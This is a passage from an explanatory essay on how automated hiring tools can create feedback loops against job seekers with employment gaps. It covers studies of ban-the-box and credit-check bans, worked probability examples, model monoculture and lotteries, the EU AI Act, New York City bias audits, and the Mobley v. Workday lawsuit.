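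According to EconoFact's *The Effects of 'Ban the Box' on the Employment of Black Men*, Black men with records gained a few callbacks under ban-the-box laws, but Black men without records lost more. Agan and Starr think employers relied on an exaggerated idea of how much conviction rates differ by race.

The evidence on jobs is less settled than the evidence on callbacks. Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, compared places that adopted ban-the-box laws at different times and found that employment among young, low-skilled Black men fell by 3.4 percentage points. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, a Census Bureau working paper, corrected errors in the record of which laws applied where. The result held in the survey with the smaller sample but not in the larger one, which had more power to detect an effect of that size. HR Dive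 also describes a 2016 study that found the laws raised employment in high-crime areas while women's opportunities shrank.

Bans on employer credit checks are a closer parallel to hiding employment gaps, because they target the possible loop between bad credit and unemployment. Corbae and Glover model that loop as a poverty trap in *Employer Credit Checks*. Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021) found in *Who Benefits from Bans on Employers' Credit Checks?* that state bans raised job finding by about 28% among unemployed people who had recently had trouble paying their bills. This is consistent with Dobbie's null result for old bankruptcies if employers care mainly about recent financial trouble.

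The same bans seem to have hurt Black job seekers. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, estimate that the bans lowered Black applicants' job-finding rate by 3 percentage points and made those who did get hired 4 points more likely to lose the job involuntarily. Their explanation is that employers' other tools, such as interviews, are about 60% noisier for Black applicants, so removing a more precise signal hurts them most.

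Suppose skill averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and two applicants, one white and one Black, both appear to have a skill of 2 in the interview and on their credit reports. The noise in each signal has a standard deviation of 1, except in the Black applicant's interview, where it is 1.6. An employer who weighs each signal by its precision estimates the white applicant's skill at 1.33 and the Black applicant's at 1.16. If a ban removes the credit reports, the estimates fall to 1.00 and 0.56. An employer with a hiring threshold of 0.9 would hire both applicants before the ban but only the white applicant after it. In Baek and Makhdoumi's model, a group that employers hire less often also becomes harder to judge, so a ban meant to break one loop could start another.

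Employers also looked for substitutes for credit checks. *"No More Credit Score": Employer Credit Check Bans and Signal Substitution* reports that employers asked for more education and experience in job advertisements. *Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets* finds that vacancies fell by 5.5% in the occupations the bans covered.

It is unknown whether hiding employment gaps would have similar effects. Every applicant in the British trial had the same name, which employers probably read as white, and all were mothers, so the trial could not have shown any difference between groups.

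The size of the penalty should set a rough limit on the shift. Suppose a visible gap reduces callbacks by 45%, as in Kroft's audit, and 30% of applicants in one group have gaps compared with 15% in another. Employers who know those shares but can't see the gaps might call back everyone in the first group 13.5% less often and everyone in the second about 7% less often. People with gaps would gain a great deal, and people without them would lose, mainly in the first group. If the penalty is only 6%, as the British estimates suggest, those drops would be under 2% and under 1%. So when the penalty is larger, hiding gaps does more good but also carries more risk. If employers exaggerate the differences between groups, as Agan and Starr suspect, the losses would be larger.

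### Giving a gap less weight

An employer can also correct what it infers from an employment gap rather than hide the gap. The simplest step is to switch off filters that reject anyone with a gap of more than six months. About 28% of the firms in the Harvard and Accenture survey appeared to have such filters. A more careful step is to give less weight to months out of work that earlier automated rejections may have caused.

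In the example of the bookkeepers who take employers' tests, able people fail half the time and others fail 80% of the time, so a failed test multiplies the odds that someone is able by 0.625. If only half of employers test applicants and the rest reject them on sight, an able person's chance of rejection is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5, or 75%, and anyone else's is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5, or 90%. Each rejection should then lower the odds less, multiplying them by 0.83. After three rejections, the chance that an applicant is able is 37%, compared with 20% after three failed tests. An employer who tests anyone with at least a 30% chance of being able would therefore test her.

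A vendor could apply the discount more precisely than a recruiter, since it knows when its own models rejected someone. For instance, it might count Petra's six months as two if its model rejected her at the end of the second month. But the discount would then ignore any real interviews she failed with other employers in the following four months, and any decline in her skills.

The case for a discount also depends on where the penalty came from. If a manager typed in a limit or guessed at a weight, the discount may simply correct a mistake. But if a model learned the penalty from data on job performance, the penalty reflects how people with gaps did on average, at least among those hired. Reducing it would probably make the model slightly less accurate, and an employer would have to accept that loss to avoid passing on other firms' rejections.

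### Letting old results expire

Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days. The newly unemployed people in the Swiss diaries submitted 11 applications a month. At that pace, one game session could affect about 120 applications if every employer used the same vendor. If results expired after 30 days, one session would affect 11.

How much retakes would help depends on how much luck affects a session. If a capable applicant has a 40% chance of a session bad enough to fail her everywhere, a single session shuts out 40% of such people, two independent sessions shut out 16%, and three shut out about 6%. But if the games measure something stable, she will fail again after spending another evening on them. Frequent retakes would also reward practice and free time. A vendor could limit that by averaging the sessions instead of keeping the best one.

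### Using different models

If two employers each use the same model to reject 40% of applicants, 40% of the people who apply to both are rejected by both. If the employers decide independently, only 16% are. The total number of rejections is the same, but independent decisions spread them across more people.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) examines whether varied models are fairer, using an example with three candidates and two firms that each have one job. Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C, and Firm 2 ranks them A, C, B. If Firm 1 chooses first, it hires A and Firm 2 hires C. If Firm 2 chooses first, it hires A and Firm 1 hires B. If both firms used the ranking A, B, C, C would never get a job, whichever firm chose first. Varied models therefore give C a chance, but only through the accident of which firm chooses first. That seems fairer than certain rejection if C is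 as good as B, but if C is plainly worse, it is harder to see why fairness would favour giving it that chance.

The total effect on the labour market may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on how much overall welfare a hiring market can lose when firms follow shared advice, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. A few people can still be seriously harmed, because a market can fill every job with good workers while firms repeatedly reject the same capable person.

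The data that models use also has to vary. Pymetrics built separate models for most positions, but they all drew on one set of game results. Two vendors that read the same résumé with the same language model would also offer little variety. An employer can't fix this alone, because the benefit depends on what other employers buy.

### Drawing lots

A lottery lets employers keep the same model and still reach different decisions. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue for using chance in such allocations in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. The idea comes partly from the philosopher John Broome's view that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it. Applicants rarely have exactly equal claims, but when their scores are close, a model often can't identify the better worker.

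Suppose the wholesaler interviews everyone who scores above 0.55, rejects everyone who scores below 0.45, and chooses half of those in between by lottery. Petra, who scored 0.46, has a 50% chance of an interview. If four employers use the same model and each runs its own lottery, the chance that all four reject her is about 6%, whereas with a fixed threshold of 0.50 they all would. Someone who scored 0.51 now faces the same 6% risk, although the fixed threshold would have guaranteed her an interview.

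If the band is narrow, a lottery only slightly lowers the employer's expected success rate. With scores spread evenly across the band, the top half averages 0.525 and the whole band averages 0.50, so the expected success rate for those places falls by 2.5 percentage points. This estimate assumes the model is right about small differences in score, and the reason for using a lottery is that it may not be. The firm can also use the randomised decisions to test for feedback.

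The lottery must use a separate draw for each client. If a vendor drew one random number for each applicant and reused it across clients, an unlucky number would hurt the applicant at every client, just as a low score does.

### The European rule on feedback loops

Unusually for a law, the European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses feedback loops. Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Developers must design them to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any loop that remains. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates.

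Because the rule applies only to systems that keep learning, it does not cover the loop in Petra's case, which needs no retraining. It is less clear whether the rule covers a supplier that sells a fixed model and replaces it each year with one trained on the old model's results. Article 10 partly fills this gap by requiring developers to examine their training data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. But both duties concern a developer's own system, and neither makes anyone responsible when a rejection at one firm lowers an applicant's score at another.

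None of this applies to hiring software yet. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has moved the start date for the Annex III rules to 2 December 2027, partly because the standards bodies had missed their deadlines. Developers who follow an official harmonised standard can presume that they comply, but by October 2026 only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the amendment mostly postponed the rules and left the law's problems in place. Developers still have no agreed test for whether they have reduced the risk of feedback loops as far as possible.

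### What New York City's audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The audit's main figure is the *impact ratio*:

a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most successful group.

Auditors calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that employers who break the law face fines of up to $1,500 per violation, though the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in December 2025.

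A tool can pass this audit and still drive a loop. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, 200 of each have employment gaps of more than six months, and the tool rejects those 400 and accepts everyone else. The selection rate is 80% for both men and women, so the impact ratio is 1. If every employer in the city used the tool, those 400 people would be rejected everywhere while their gaps kept growing, and each year's audit would give the same result. The audit can't detect this because it compares groups at one employer in one period, whereas a loop affects the same person at several employers over time.

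Pooled figures can also hide unequal treatment of the groups the audit does cover, as they did at pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues found that 31% of Black applicants there had applied to at least one position that fell short of the four-fifths guideline for Black applicants. In architecture and engineering, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.65, although the data covered only eight positions.

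Selection rates don't show whether a tool is accurate, either. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* explains that a model could be perfectly accurate for one group and no better than chance for another while selecting the same share of both. Those selected from the second group would do worse in the job. Retraining on their results could lower the group's scores and start the loop, even at a firm with a clean audit.

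### Protection for people who are out of work

In most places, employers may legally hold unemployment against an applicant. A National Employment Law Project survey, cited by the software company Case IQ, found more than 150 job advertisements that excluded people without a job. New Jersey banned such advertisements in 2011. New York City went further in 2013 and barred employers from basing hiring decisions on an applicant's unemployment without a substantial job-related reason.

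A ban on advertisements does little to break the loop, because the loop depends on the length of an applicant's employment gap rather than on unemployment itself. An employer can drop the words "must be currently employed" and keep its six-month filter. New York's rule on hiring decisions goes further, but an applicant can use it only if she knows why she was rejected.

People with gaps may have a stronger claim under ordinary discrimination law. Kristal and colleagues note that more than 70% of British women who worked full time before having a child take 6 to 18 months out of paid work afterwards. A filter on gaps could therefore reject far more women than men, which American law forbids unless the employer can justify the filter.

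A loop causes trouble at the justification stage. According to Brookings, an employer can defend a screening method by showing that it predicts job performance, and a model does this almost by definition because its developers trained it to predict. An employer could therefore defend even the stable model in the bookkeepers' example, whose scores had helped produce the results they predicted. To rebut that defense, the applicant would need the kind of experiment that only the employer can run. She could also win by identifying an equally useful method that rejects fewer women, and asking for years instead of dates is an obvious candidate.

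### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, is the main American test of who is responsible for automated rejections. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. Derek Mobley says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants with age-discrimination claims to join a collective action, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

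The case has not gone to trial. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age collective and to deny the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that its customers make the decisions and choose which features to switch on, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence its AI features scored them at all. Judge Rita Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

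Neither side's rejection counts prove much. At the 4.7% interview rate in Kroft's audit, someone who made 100 applications would have about a 0.8% chance of getting no interviews, if each decision were independent. Among a million such applicants, around 8,000 would have Mobley's experience by chance. Workday says the plaintiffs report rejection or silence from both the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. But most applications to any employer end that way, so the comparison would need success rates to reveal a difference.

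Mills reports that since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut can't defend against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of AI. If the California court holds Workday responsible for its customers' rejections of applicants, vendors would have a strong reason to check how the same person fares across clients. A ruling for Mobley would still not forbid penalising applicants for time out of work, since none of the claims is about employment gaps.
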